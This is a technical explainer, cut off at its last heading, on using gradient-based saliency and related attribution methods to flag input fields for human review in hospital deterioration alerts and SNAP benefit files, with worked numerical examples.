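# Using gradient-based saliency to flag input fields for human review in high-stakes decisions: method, thresholds and reliability

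## What a field flag is for

Gradient-based saliency techniques measure how strongly a machine-learning model's output responds to each of its inputs. They come from image recognition, where they map the pixels that most affect a classification, but the same calculation works on a table. A hospital record or a benefit application is a row of fields, which are single entries such as age, income or creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function). When a model turns the row into a risk score, the calculation can also give each field a number for how strongly the score responds to it. Software then marks, or flags, the fields with the highest numbers so that the person responsible for the decision can check those first.

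Field flags appeal to reviewers who are short of time. Whether the flags mark the right fields depends on what the reviewer is looking for, which could be a wrong entry, the reason for the prediction, or a sign that the prediction is mistaken. A gradient does not directly measure any of these.

### Two places where nobody can check everything

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a deterioration alert that Stanford Hospital introduced on four general medical units during 2021. A commercial model uses 31 clinical measures from the electronic record to recalculate a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65, the system automatically alerts the patient's nurse and physician, who hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible reasons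 for the decline. The protocol requires no particular treatment, so the clinicians still decide what to do. The score of 65 is a decision threshold, the level of output at which the system starts to treat a case as positive.

Nobody will verify 31 measures at every alert, and alerts can be very frequent. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* that one large Brisbane hospital had about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, against some 116,000 admissions. They interviewed fifteen nurses and doctors there and at a smaller hospital nearby. One complaint was that a single odd reading could trigger an alert, as when an unusually high respiratory rate raised a patient's score and prompted a needless one.

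Figures from Seoul National University Hospital suggest that this is not rare. Its alerting system used limits on individual vital signs rather than a risk model, and it issued 7,523 alerts in about a year. You, Jung and colleagues (2021) report in *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* that the rapid response team acted on 14.8% of the alerts, and that recording errors, mostly human slips in charting, accounted for about two thirds of the false alarms. The entry to check is obvious when an alert comes from a limit on one vital sign, but not when a model combines 31 measures into one number. A field flag is meant to show the reviewer which entry to check in that case.

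The administrative example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. A caseworker enters details such as wages, rent and household members, which the state uses to calculate the benefit. The national payment error rate, which counts dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024 (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*). From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs. One remedy is to have an experienced colleague recheck files before benefits are paid, but states lack the staff to recheck every detail of every file. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of using the available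 staff time, ranking whole files by risk and marking particular discrepancies inside them.

### From gradient to flag

In an invented example, a 71-year-old patient on a surgical ward has a respiratory rate of 28 breaths per minute, a heart rate of 96, a systolic blood pressure of 118, an oxygen saturation of 94% and a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. A model puts her risk of deterioration at 0.68, and the decision threshold is 0.65. If raising only her respiratory rate to 29 would move the output to 0.70, the output rises by about 0.02 for each extra breath per minute. That rate of change is the gradient for the field. One junior doctor in the Brisbane interviews wanted something close to this, a way to change a value and see the patient's score update. The gradient shows how the score would respond to small changes, and one calculation covers every field.

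Raw gradients, however, depend on units. Suppose the output rises by 0.05 for each additional mg/dL of creatinine. Creatinine then has a larger gradient than breathing rate, although 1 mg/dL is a big change in a patient's blood and one breath per minute is a very small change. Designers therefore take the absolute value of each gradient and rescale it into a sensitivity score that is comparable across units. Any field whose score exceeds a review threshold gets a flag. This threshold is separate from the decision threshold, which applies to the output for the whole case, so a hospital can change one without changing the other.

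*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) points out that gradient-based methods cannot work on models without a usable slope, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The risk model in Chohlas-Wood's simulation has the same problem because it consists of "gradient-boosted" trees, and a tree's output changes in steps and is flat between them. The "gradient" in the name refers to the training procedure.

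The Stanford model is a form of logistic regression, so it has gradients, but they are not very informative. Logistic regression gives each field a fixed weight. As long as the fields enter the model untransformed, the ranking of their gradients is the same for every patient, and a single fixed list would work as well. Flags that vary from case to case need a more complex model, such as a neural network, which may not improve accuracy much. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) compared models that predicted which Danish students would complete their degrees. A transformer (the kind of network behind language models) scored 69.6% on a standard measure of ranking quality, and logistic regression scored 68.5%.

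### Three jobs for one number

The closest published precedent for a gradient-based field flag comes from medical billing. In *Deep Claim*, Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020) used 2.9 million claims from two US health systems to build a neural network that predicts which insurance claims a payer will refuse. For each claim, they computed the size of the gradient for every input and called it a "suspiciousness score", which they defined as the sensitivity of the outcome to the field's value. They proposed flagging fields that scored above a preset level, such as 0.8, so that staff could review and amend them before submission.

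Kim and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of three different things: that changing the field would flip the decision, that the field contributed most to the decision, and that its information may be missing or incorrect. Any one of these can be true of a field without the others. Their paper reports the accuracy of the predictions in detail but leaves to future work whether the highlighted fields help billing staff. No published trial appears to have tested gradient-based field flags with people reviewing tabular cases. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that clinicians have tried out other kinds of explanation, usually in groups of fewer than 25.

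The first use of a field flag is to find wrong entries. For this, a reviewer needs an estimate of suspicion, the chance that a recorded value is wrong. Estimating it requires comparing the value with something else, such as the patient's earlier readings, a pay stub or the limits of human physiology. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes such a procedure for scientific data, which scores each record on physical plausibility, consensus and a model's assessment, and puts the most suspect records first in the queue for human review. Computing a gradient involves no such comparison. Suppose a nurse counted 18 breaths and typed 28. The sensitivity score for respiratory rate is high, so the flag appears and someone catches the mistake. But the score would have been just as high if she had counted 28. If she had mistyped the patient's age instead, and the model barely responds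 to age, the error would have gone unflagged. The gradient does indicate where a small error would matter to the output, which is useful, but the reviewer also needs an estimate of suspicion.

Explaining the prediction is a different task. Doctors in the Brisbane interviews wanted to see the relative size and direction of each variable's effect, but a sensitivity score measures the slope at the recorded value, which can be a poor guide to how much that value contributed. Suppose the nurse swaps the digits of the respiratory rate and types 82. Risk models usually squeeze their output into the range from 0 to 1, and the curve flattens near both ends. With 82 in the field, the output is close to 1, and 81 or 83 would barely change it, so the gradient is near zero for the entry that raised the predicted risk. Here the score also fails to identify an absurd value as an error. Rescaling the scores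 within each record may still leave respiratory rate at the top of the list, but a fixed review threshold could miss it. The scores also don't show the direction of the effect, because the designers dropped the sign. An attribution, which is a number that assigns part of a prediction to a field, can avoid this near-zero gradient by comparing the recorded value with a reference value, such as a normal respiratory rate.

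A flag might also serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong. This use depends on the margin, the distance between the output and the decision threshold. The invented patient's margin is 0.03 and the gradient is 0.02 per breath, so two fewer breaths would cancel the alert. When the gradient is steep and the margin is small, a small change in the field could reverse the decision.

Fragile decisions are often correct, though, and some wrong decisions look stable. *iStructTab* (2026), which presents a model for combined image and tabular data, reports a measure closely related to the margin, the gap in probability between the two most likely classes. The gap averaged 0.954 for correct predictions and 0.717 for incorrect ones, but some incorrect predictions had large gaps. In those cases, both the margin and the gradient may look normal. A prediction can also be wrong because relevant information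 is missing from every field. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the model's score can be completely stable and still be wrong.

### Flagging a field or sending the whole case

A field flag shows a reviewer where to look in a case that is already open. Choosing which cases to open is a separate decision, and it can be based on the risk score alone. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a system with two cutoffs on the model's output. The system decides automatically below the lower cutoff and above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a person. If the probabilities are accurate and only a fixed number of cases can be reviewed, reviewing those nearest 0.5 gets the most decisions right. Their analysis assumes that the reviewer never errs, and it does not cover where in the file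 the reviewer should look.

SNAP agencies have tried both kinds of review, using rules instead of gradients. Thorn and colleagues describe a Wisconsin tool that selects files by traits such as household size and earned income. A second person then reviews the entire file before the state issues benefits. Virginia's tool flags specific contradictions within a file, such as expenses with no income, and the caseworker must correct each one or mark it inapplicable and explain why. However, some Virginia caseworkers type "N/A" into the comment box to get past the screen. Utah, like Wisconsin, selected whole cases. It held them for up to 24 hours, but reviewers seldom reached them in time, and the state dropped the hold in 2024.

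Flagging individual fields can save reviewers time. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there, while checking one flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. On those assumptions, among the jurisdictions where both approaches could reach the 6% target, reviewing by risk score alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as combining risk scores with flags. The saving depends a good deal on these assumptions. It also does not carry over to gradient-based flags, because Chohlas-Wood's flags come from a hypothetical language model that searches directly for wrong entries by comparing them with the applicant's documents.

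The two levels can also be combined. *Is This Working?*, a guide for state agencies by Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, recommends brief checks of many files over full audits of a few. It suggests that a simple model can supply one list of elements to check in every file, and that a more sophisticated one may be able to highlight the fields worth checking in a specific case.

### Why use flags, and why hesitate

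The main argument for flags is that reviewers have limited attention. A reviewer with five minutes will skip most fields anyway, and a flag gives them some basis for choosing which. Calculating the flags also takes little computing, which helps when scores refresh every 15 minutes. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Cards* that plain gradients have no settings to tune, and that simple gradient methods often need less computing than methods that repeatedly alter the inputs and record the change in output. A flag also gives reviewers something specific to check, which a risk score of 0.68 alone does not. The nurse can recount the breaths, and the caseworker can open the pay stub.

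A missing flag means only that the model responds weakly to that field, but reviewers can easily mistake it for clearance. Nurses in Brisbane described the same false reassurance about whole patients. Colleagues who suspected a decline held back because the score had not crossed its threshold. Clinicians there also warned of tunnel vision, in which an early hint about the diagnosis draws attention away from more likely causes.

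Many SNAP errors cannot be found by reading the file. Mathematica, a research organisation, reports from recent quality-control data that reviewers identify 31% of errors from the case record alone and 43% only by interviewing the client. Some of that 43% are in a field, such as wages, where a flag might have led someone to ask. But an undeclared job has no entry to flag, so a reviewer who stops after the last flag will not ask about it.

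## Computing a sensitivity score for each field

The sensitivity score for a field is the absolute value of a partial derivative. If $f$ is the model's output and $x_j$ is the value recorded in field $j$, then

$$s_j=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

at the values in the record. The partial derivative is the gradient for that field.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability to explain a single classification. Its sign shows whether increasing a field would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. Their most realistic test used a table of counts of 142 molecular substructures in 6,512 chemical compounds, and the model predicted which compounds cause mutations. For most compounds that contained an epoxide (a small reactive ring), the gradient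 for the epoxide count was positive. For steroids it was nearly always just below zero, which matches an exception chemists described in 1983. Because the model was nonlinear, the same field could strongly affect the prediction for one record and hardly affect it for another.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the calculation to deep image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. Near a given image, they approximated the network's score by a linear function whose weights are the gradients. Small changes to the pixels with the largest weights move the score most. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the gradients in one pass backwards from the output.

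The full calculation for a table has five steps:

1. Choose the output to differentiate, usually the probability or the number the model computes just before it.
2. Run the model on the record.
3. Differentiate the output with respect to every input column.
4. Rescale the gradients so that fields in different units are comparable, and drop the signs.
5. Combine the columns that belong to one field into a single score.

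The choice of output, the choice of scale and the rule for combining columns can each change which fields the software flags.

### One patient, four fields

An invented model that predicts deterioration from four fields makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

$$\text{logit}=-9+0.04\,\text{age}+0.9\,\text{creatinine}+0.05\,\text{heart rate}+0.6\,\text{prior admissions}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the model turns it into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. A 70-year-old with a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, a heart rate of 90 and one prior admission has a logit of 0.7 and a probability of 0.668. In a model of this form, the gradient of the probability with respect to each field is the field's weight times $p(1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.222 for this patient.

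| Field | Value | Gradient of the probability | Standard deviation | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 0.0089 | 15 | 0.133 |
| Creatinine | 2.0 | 0.1995 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| Heart rate | 90 | 0.0111 | 18 | 0.200 |
| Prior admissions | 1 | 0.1330 | 1.3 | 0.173 |

Creatinine ranks first by raw gradient, by a wide margin, when it is measured in mg/dL. Many hospitals record it in micromoles per litre instead, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. In that unit the gradient is 0.0023, and creatinine ranks last.

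Multiplying each gradient by the standard deviation of its field removes the dependence on units. The rescaled score estimates how far the output would move if the field shifted by one standard deviation. Heart rate now ranks first and creatinine third. The score is still an estimate, because it uses the slope at one point and the curve bends. A heart rate 18 beats higher would raise the probability by 0.164, and one 18 beats lower would reduce it by 0.218.

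The standard deviation depends on whose records the designers use. If they used records from a kidney clinic where creatinine has a standard deviation of 3.0 mg/dL, the creatinine score would be 0.599, again the highest of any field. Typing errors in the historical data also inflate standard deviations, so a measure that ignores extreme values, such as the interquartile range, is safer. A standard deviation measures how much patients differ from each other, which may differ from the size of a typical recording error. Designers need to estimate each field's error rate separately.

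Many models standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as Baehrens and colleagues did with their data. The gradient with respect to a standardised column is already the rescaled score, so multiplying it by the standard deviation counts the scale twice.

### Saturation

Suppose someone types the heart rate as 190 instead of 90. The logit rises to 5.7 and the probability to 0.997. The curve is almost flat there, as it was for the respiratory rate mistyped as 82, so $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0033 and the rescaled score for heart rate falls from 0.200 to 0.003. The other three scores shrink by the same factor of about 67. A review threshold of 0.15 therefore flags heart rate, prior admissions and creatinine in the correct record but flags nothing in the mistyped one.

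The curve is just as flat at the low end. If the typist drops the zero and enters 9, the probability falls to 0.034 and the heart-rate score to 0.029. This error is more dangerous because it would cancel an alert as well as the flags.

One remedy is to differentiate the logit instead of the probability. The logit doesn't flatten out, so the rescaled heart-rate score is 0.9 whether the recorded value is 90, 190 or 9. But this model is a logistic regression, so every patient gets the same scores of 0.9 for heart rate, 0.60 for age, 0.72 for creatinine and 0.78 for prior admissions. The probability's gradients vary only through the common factor $p(1-p)$, which changes how many fields exceed a review threshold but not their order. With a neural network, the logit's gradients can differ from case to case, so the remedy has a smaller drawback.

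Simonyan and colleagues also differentiated the network's class scores before converting them to probabilities. When generating images to typify a class, they had noticed that an image can raise the class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. In a risk model with one output for "deteriorates" and another for "stays stable", the probability depends on the difference between the two scores, so a designer who wants the equivalent of the logit should differentiate that difference. The gradient of the "deteriorates" score alone misses any effect a field has through the "stays stable" score.

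The model's response to a field can also be flat at some values, and switching to the logit does not help there. Baehrens and colleagues describe a cluster of points with a different class on either side. At the centre of the cluster, the probability peaks and the gradient is zero, although moving in either direction would change the class. A body temperature of 37 °C could behave this way in a risk model, because both fever and hypothermia raise the risk. The second derivative can show that such a field matters, but it takes some extra computation and does not show which direction matters more. If the output is flat over a whole region, second derivatives are zero as well.

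### Smoothing and multiplying

Gradients can also be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply, while the classification stayed correct. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients:

$$\hat g_j(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

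"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the input's range and reports little visible improvement beyond 50 samples. Its evidence is visual inspection of images, so these settings are only a starting point for tabular data. Noise also suits continuous fields such as heart rate better than counts such as prior admissions, where it produces impossible values like 1.2.

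SmoothGrad helps when the slope is jagged, but the invented model's slope is already smooth. With noise of a fifth of a standard deviation added to every field, the heart-rate score for the correct record falls only from 0.200 to 0.197. For the record with a heart rate of 190, it stays at 0.003 because all the noisy copies lie on the same flat stretch. Designers also have to decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. Around a temperature of 37 °C, the noisy copies have positive and negative gradients that cancel in a plain average. Taking absolute values first prevents this cancellation.

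A second variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the recorded value:

$$a_j=x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

This is an attribution, and it is exact in a linear model. For the invented patient's logit, the four products are 2.8 for age, 1.8 for creatinine, 4.5 for heart rate and 0.6 for prior admissions. They add up to 9.7, and subtracting the constant 9 gives the logit of 0.7. On the probability scale, the products add up to 2.15, so they don't divide the probability of 0.668 into parts. For a field with a positive value, the product on this scale still measures how the probability responds to a proportional change in that field. The product for creatinine is 0.399, so a 10% rise in creatinine adds about 0.04 to the probability.

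Multiplying the gradient by the value removes the problem of units, because switching to micromoles makes the value 88.4 times larger and the gradient 88.4 times smaller. But it also gives any field with a value of zero a score of zero, however sensitive the model is to that field. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black pixels have the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. In a table, the same happens to the prior admissions field for a patient with none recorded. This is a serious gap for error-checking, because a wrong zero is a likely mistake when another hospital holds the patient's history.

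When inputs are standardised, gradient times input gives a score of 0 to fields at their training average instead of fields with a raw value of 0. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to standardised clinical measurements to find which of them drive a transformer's internal representation. A patient whose glucose equals the training average has a standardised glucose of 0, so the glucose field scores 0. That is acceptable for extracting general rules from groups of patients, which is the paper's purpose, but a review flag based on this score would never select the most ordinary-looking entries.

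### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients take the comparison with a reference value seriously. The method picks a reference record $x'$, moves in a straight line from it to the actual record $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. The reference here is a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.0, a heart rate of 80 and no prior admissions, whose probability is 0.154. The invented patient's probability is 0.668, a rise of 0.514. Integrated gradients assign 0.086 of this rise to age, 0.193 to creatinine, 0.107 to heart rate and 0.128 to prior admissions. Creatinine ranks first here, whereas heart rate had the highest sensitivity score. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The patient's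 creatinine is far above the reference and accounts for much of the rise. Her heart rate is only ten beats above the reference, but it is in a range where a change of one standard deviation would change the probability a good deal.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, each of which needs a backward pass. With five evenly spaced points, the total for this patient is 0.515, close to the true 0.514. Deep networks usually need more points. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference in output, so if they do not, the designer should use more points.

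The methods differ most when the heart rate is wrong:

| Score for heart rate | Recorded as 90 | Mistyped as 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled gradient of the probability | 0.200 | 0.003 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 0.197 | 0.003 |
| Rescaled gradient of the logit | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Gradient times input, on the logit | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients, on the probability | 0.107 | 0.626 |

Integrated gradients give the mistyped heart rate of 190 a high score, 0.626, because the line from the reference value of 80 passes through the steep part of the curve before it reaches the flat part. But the score is high because 190 is far from 80, so a patient whose heart really beats 190 times a minute gets the same score.

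The opposite mistake reverses the result. Suppose the heart rate is really 130 and a nurse enters 80. The probability should be 0.937, but the recorded value gives 0.550. Integrated gradients assign heart rate a score of zero because 80 is the reference value. The rescaled gradient is 0.223, the highest of the four fields, because the entered value puts the patient near the steepest part of the curve. A designer who wants to catch both mistakes could flag a field when either score is high, but this would produce more flags.

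The choice of reference can therefore change the scores substantially. Moving the reference heart rate from 80 to 90 reduces the original patient's heart-rate attribution from 0.107 to zero. A single "normal" patient may suit a ward, but it is less clear what a normal household would be for benefit applications. The usual way of reporting integrated gradients is also unsuitable for flagging fields. In *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026) computed integrated gradients for tables of gene activity and reported their average absolute values for each type of cancer. These averages show which genes matter to the model in general, but a reviewer needs the attributions for one record.

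### Categories, counts and gaps

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but many fields cannot change by a small amount. Prior admissions can go from 1 to 2, which raises the invented patient's probability by 0.118, or from 1 to 0, which lowers it by 0.143. The gradient of 0.133 lies between the two and is a fair summary here, but it may not be for a larger change or a more irregular model. The alternative is a forward difference, which changes the value by a whole step and records the change in the output. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) reviews this approach and a version for categories.

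Categories such as type of ward usually enter a model as several columns, with a 1 in the column for the recorded ward and 0 in the others. The software can compute a gradient for each column, but the gradient describes a fractional change, such as from 0 to 0.01 in the surgical column, that no real patient's record could show. The field also ends up with several gradients. Simonyan and colleagues had the same problem with the red, green and blue values of a pixel and kept the largest gradient. Other designers add the gradients or take the square root of the sum of their squares. If three columns each have a gradient of 0.10, the field scores 0.10 by the first rule, 0.30 by the second and 0.17 by the third. Adding favours fields with many categories, so a list of 40 diagnoses could outrank every other field simply because it has 40 columns.

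When several columns come from the same number, the designer has to add their effects with their signs before taking the absolute value, instead of applying any of those rules. For example, a model might use both age and age squared. If the probability rises by 0.020 per year through the first column and falls by 0.015 per year through the second, an error of one year changes the probability by 0.005. Keeping only the largest effect would overstate the sensitivity fourfold.

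For most categorical fields, substitution is the simplest option. The software runs the model once with each possible category and takes the largest change in output as the score. A reviewer can understand the result directly ("if this were a medical ward, the risk would be 0.51"). However, the score is not on the same scale as a gradient multiplied by a standard deviation, so someone has to decide how to rank the two kinds of score together.

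Lotfian Delouee and colleagues instead use attention weights for categories, which are the numbers a transformer uses to weigh one part of its input when processing another. They rescale the gradient scores and the attention weights so that each set adds up to one, then average them. They warn that attention can be noisy for a single patient, so they average it over many patients, which isn't possible when flagging one record.

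Missing values need separate treatment. Models commonly fill the gap with a typical number, and some add an indicator, an extra column that equals 1 when the value is missing. The gradient for the filled-in number shows how much the model responds to a value nobody measured. The gradient for the indicator shows how the output would change if the value were slightly more missing, but a real patient's value is either missing or present. If gaps are filled with the median, as Lotfian Delouee and colleagues do, gradient times input can be close to zero for every gap, because the median is usually near zero after standardisation.

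Trying plausible values for a missing field is more informative. If the invented patient had no creatinine result, a creatinine of 1.0 would give a probability of 0.450 and a creatinine of 3.0 would give 0.832. With a decision threshold of 0.65, the decision would depend on the missing result, so the useful flag is a request to order the test.

### School transcripts in Denmark

In the Danish admissions study, Nielsen and colleagues used gradient times input to examine a transformer whose input entries are all categories. The transformer predicts which students will complete their degrees, treating each student's history as a sequence of events. An event such as a mathematics grade has several aspects, including the grade itself, the course, its level and the type of examination. Each aspect corresponds to a column in the original table, so it is the closest equivalent to a field.

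They first convert every continuous number into a percentile category, after trimming the most extreme 5% at either end. The network then represents each category by an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that it learns during training. The embedding is what makes a gradient possible. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call gradient attribution undefined for categorical inputs, and that is true of a category's label, but the numbers in an embedding can change by small amounts. Nielsen and colleagues multiply each of the 512 numbers by its gradient and combine the products into one score for aspect $c$ of event $i$:

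$$\text{Attr}_{ic}=\sqrt{\sum_{h}\left(E_{ich}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial E_{ich}}\right)^2}$$

Here $E_{ich}$ is the $h$-th number in the embedding. The score for a whole event, such as one line of a transcript, is the sum of its aspects' scores. An admissions officer could use the event scores to choose a line to verify and the aspect scores to choose an entry within that line.

The network's design limits what those aspect scores can show. The model first adds up the embeddings of all the aspects in an event, so a small change to the grade's embedding affects the output exactly as an equal change to the course's embedding would. Their gradients are therefore identical, and a plain gradient score would rate every aspect of an event the same. Only the multiplication by the embedding separates the scores, so the ranking within an event depends as much on the embedding values the network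 learned for each category as on its response to this student.

When an aspect does not apply to an event, the model uses a placeholder whose embedding is all zeros, so gradient times input gives it a score of exactly zero. If a clerical error left an aspect blank, the method could not flag it. The score for a grade point average also does not measure the effect of raising it slightly, because the average is converted to a percentile. The model treats the 60th and 61st percentiles as separate categories, and the encoding does not mark them as adjacent.

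Nielsen and colleagues chose this formula because earlier work on language models found that it came closest to the words people marked as important. Faithfulness, the degree to which a score describes what the model actually does, is a different standard and needs other tests. They present scores for part of one student's sequence and for a set of 100 sequences as an illustration, and say that saliency methods can offer only "plausible explanations" of the transformer. They considered fitting a simpler model to imitate the transformer and explaining that model instead, but decided that a simple table could not represent such detailed histories.

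### Tree models

Decision trees have no useful gradient. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example of a tree for credit applications. The tree rejects anyone who already has a loan with the bank, then anyone with a balance below 10,354.5, and then anyone aged 26 or under. It would reject a 40-year-old with no loan and a balance of 10,300. The gradient is zero for every field, even though she would get the loan if her balance were 55 higher. At the cutoff, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

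Marton's method trains trees with gradients. It uses the hard yes-or-no split to compute the prediction and a smooth substitute when it works backwards to improve the tree. This solves a training problem, but the finished tree still consists of hard splits, so the gradient of its output with respect to a balance or an age is still zero.

A forward difference works for trees, but the result depends on the step size. Adding 50 to the applicant's balance changes nothing, while adding 100 reverses the decision. One standard deviation is a reasonable default because it matches the scaling of gradient scores, but trying several steps in both directions is better. Another option, which also handles gross errors, is to replace the value with a reference value. In the invented patient's record, replacing the mistyped heart rate of 190 with 80 lowers the probability by 0.447.

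For classifiers without a usable gradient, Baehrens and colleagues propose labeling a set of points with the original model, fitting a smooth model to those labels and differentiating the smooth model. In one of their examples, on handwritten digits, the two models gave different labels on only 2% of test cases. But the labels record only which side of the boundary each point is on, so two classifiers that label every point identically get identical explanations, even if one is far more confident than the other. If a flag depends on how close a case is to the decision threshold, this method discards the information that matters most, and a forward difference on the original model is the better choice.

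### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are no longer the strongest default for tables. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new table by taking the labelled rows as part of its input. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a model that ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark. But tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still had the best results on tables with very many rows and on data from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data.

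Since these models are neural networks, backpropagation can in principle supply a gradient for each cell of the table, but the way TabPFN-3.5 encodes cells makes that gradient hard to trust. The model represents a number by its standardised value, a set of sine and cosine waves computed from it, and its rank among the training values in the same column. The rank changes only when the number passes a training value, and its derivative is zero everywhere in between, so backpropagation misses any influence that runs through the rank. The waves may also make the gradient fluctuate over short distances, a problem SmoothGrad was designed to address. Categories can enter as arbitrary code numbers, in which case the gradient describes a meaningless move, such as from diagnosis 17 towards diagnosis 18. For missing values, the model fills in the column's mean and adds an indicator, so a substitution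 test is again more useful than a gradient.

The final prediction also combines eight runs on rearranged versions of the table. A gradient from one run would describe only part of the prediction, so the software would have to average the gradients from all eight. Simonyan and colleagues similarly averaged the saliency maps from ten crops of the same image.

People who explain these models mostly use Shapley values. The Shapley value of a field is the average change in the prediction when the field's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the fields could become known. Computing it requires no gradient, but the number of field combinations doubles with each added field and exceeds two billion for 31 fields, so software approximates it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that storing intermediate results makes the calculation up to 120 times faster. *Real-Time Explanations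 for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds the estimation of Shapley values into the model, so the model returns them with each prediction. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) argues that importance scores computed after the fact do not reveal the internal mechanisms behind a decision, and studies the model's internal representations instead.

A forward difference is probably the most practical way to flag fields with these models. It measures the response of the complete model, including the part that runs through ranks. It also takes little compute, because the model processes the labelled rows once and can then score new rows in well under a second. A record with 31 fields needs 62 extra rows, two per field, with the field raised by one standard deviation in one row and lowered by one standard deviation in the other. The model can score them all in a single batch.

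## Weighing sensitivity by the chance that a value is wrong

Rescaling gradients by the standard deviation does not account for some fields being wrong much more often than others. Hospital software usually copies a patient's age from a registration record that several people have already seen, while the number of prior admissions will be wrong whenever another hospital holds part of the history. A field is worth checking when an error in it is plausible and would also move the output, but the gradient measures only how far the output would move.

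### Expected change in output

Let $e_j$ be the error in field $j$, meaning the recorded value minus the true one. If a reviewer corrects the field, the output moves by roughly $e_j$ times the gradient. Nobody knows $e_j$ before checking, but a designer can average over the errors that might be there. A correct value adds nothing to this average. What remains is the suspicion $\pi_j$ (the chance that the value is wrong), the average size $m_j$ of an error when there is one, and the gradient:

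$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_j|\approx \pi_j\, m_j\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The formula uses the size of each error and ignores its sign, because otherwise a field that clerks overstate as often as they understate would score zero.

For the invented 70-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.668, plausible error rates give these results:

| Field | Chance of error | Typical error | Gradient | Expected change |
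|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.001 | 10 years | 0.0089 | 0.0001 |
| Creatinine | 0.01 | 1.0 mg/dL | 0.1995 | 0.0020 |
| Heart rate | 0.02 | 20 beats | 0.0111 | 0.0044 |
| Prior admissions | 0.10 | 1 admission | 0.1330 | 0.0133 |

Heart rate had the highest rescaled gradient, but prior admissions now ranks first, with three times heart rate's score. The size of a typical error replaces the standard deviation in making the units comparable.

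The column of error rates is the weak point because its values are often little better than guesses, even though software can compute the gradient to many decimal places. Prior admissions ranks above heart rate only if its chance of error is above about 3.3%, and a hospital that has never audited the field may not know whether the true figure is 3% or 10%.

### When to rerun the model

The formula assumes that the slope at the recorded value holds across the whole error. This is nearly true for this patient. To check, the software can rerun the model with each field raised and then lowered by one typical error, average the two changes in its output, and multiply that average by the chance of error. This gives 0.0130 for prior admissions, 0.0042 for heart rate and 0.0019 for creatinine.

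The approximation fails badly when someone has typed a heart rate of 190 instead of 90. Going by the slope at 190, a correction of 100 beats would lower the probability by 0.017. The actual drop is 0.329, about twenty times as much. The safer calculation puts possible true values into the record and reruns the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_j|=\sum_v P(v\mid\text{record})\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x_{j\to v})\bigr|$$

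Here $v$ runs over the values that could be the true one, and $x_{j\to v}$ is the record with $v$ in field $j$. This takes a few model runs per field, which is practical for a table with a few dozen fields. Designers need these runs for large errors as well as for decision trees, categories and missing values. To reduce the number of runs, they can rerun the model only for the fields whose values are most likely to be wrong. That shortlist would include the heart rate of 190, whereas a shortlist of the fields with the highest gradient scores would omit it.

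### Selective editing in statistical offices

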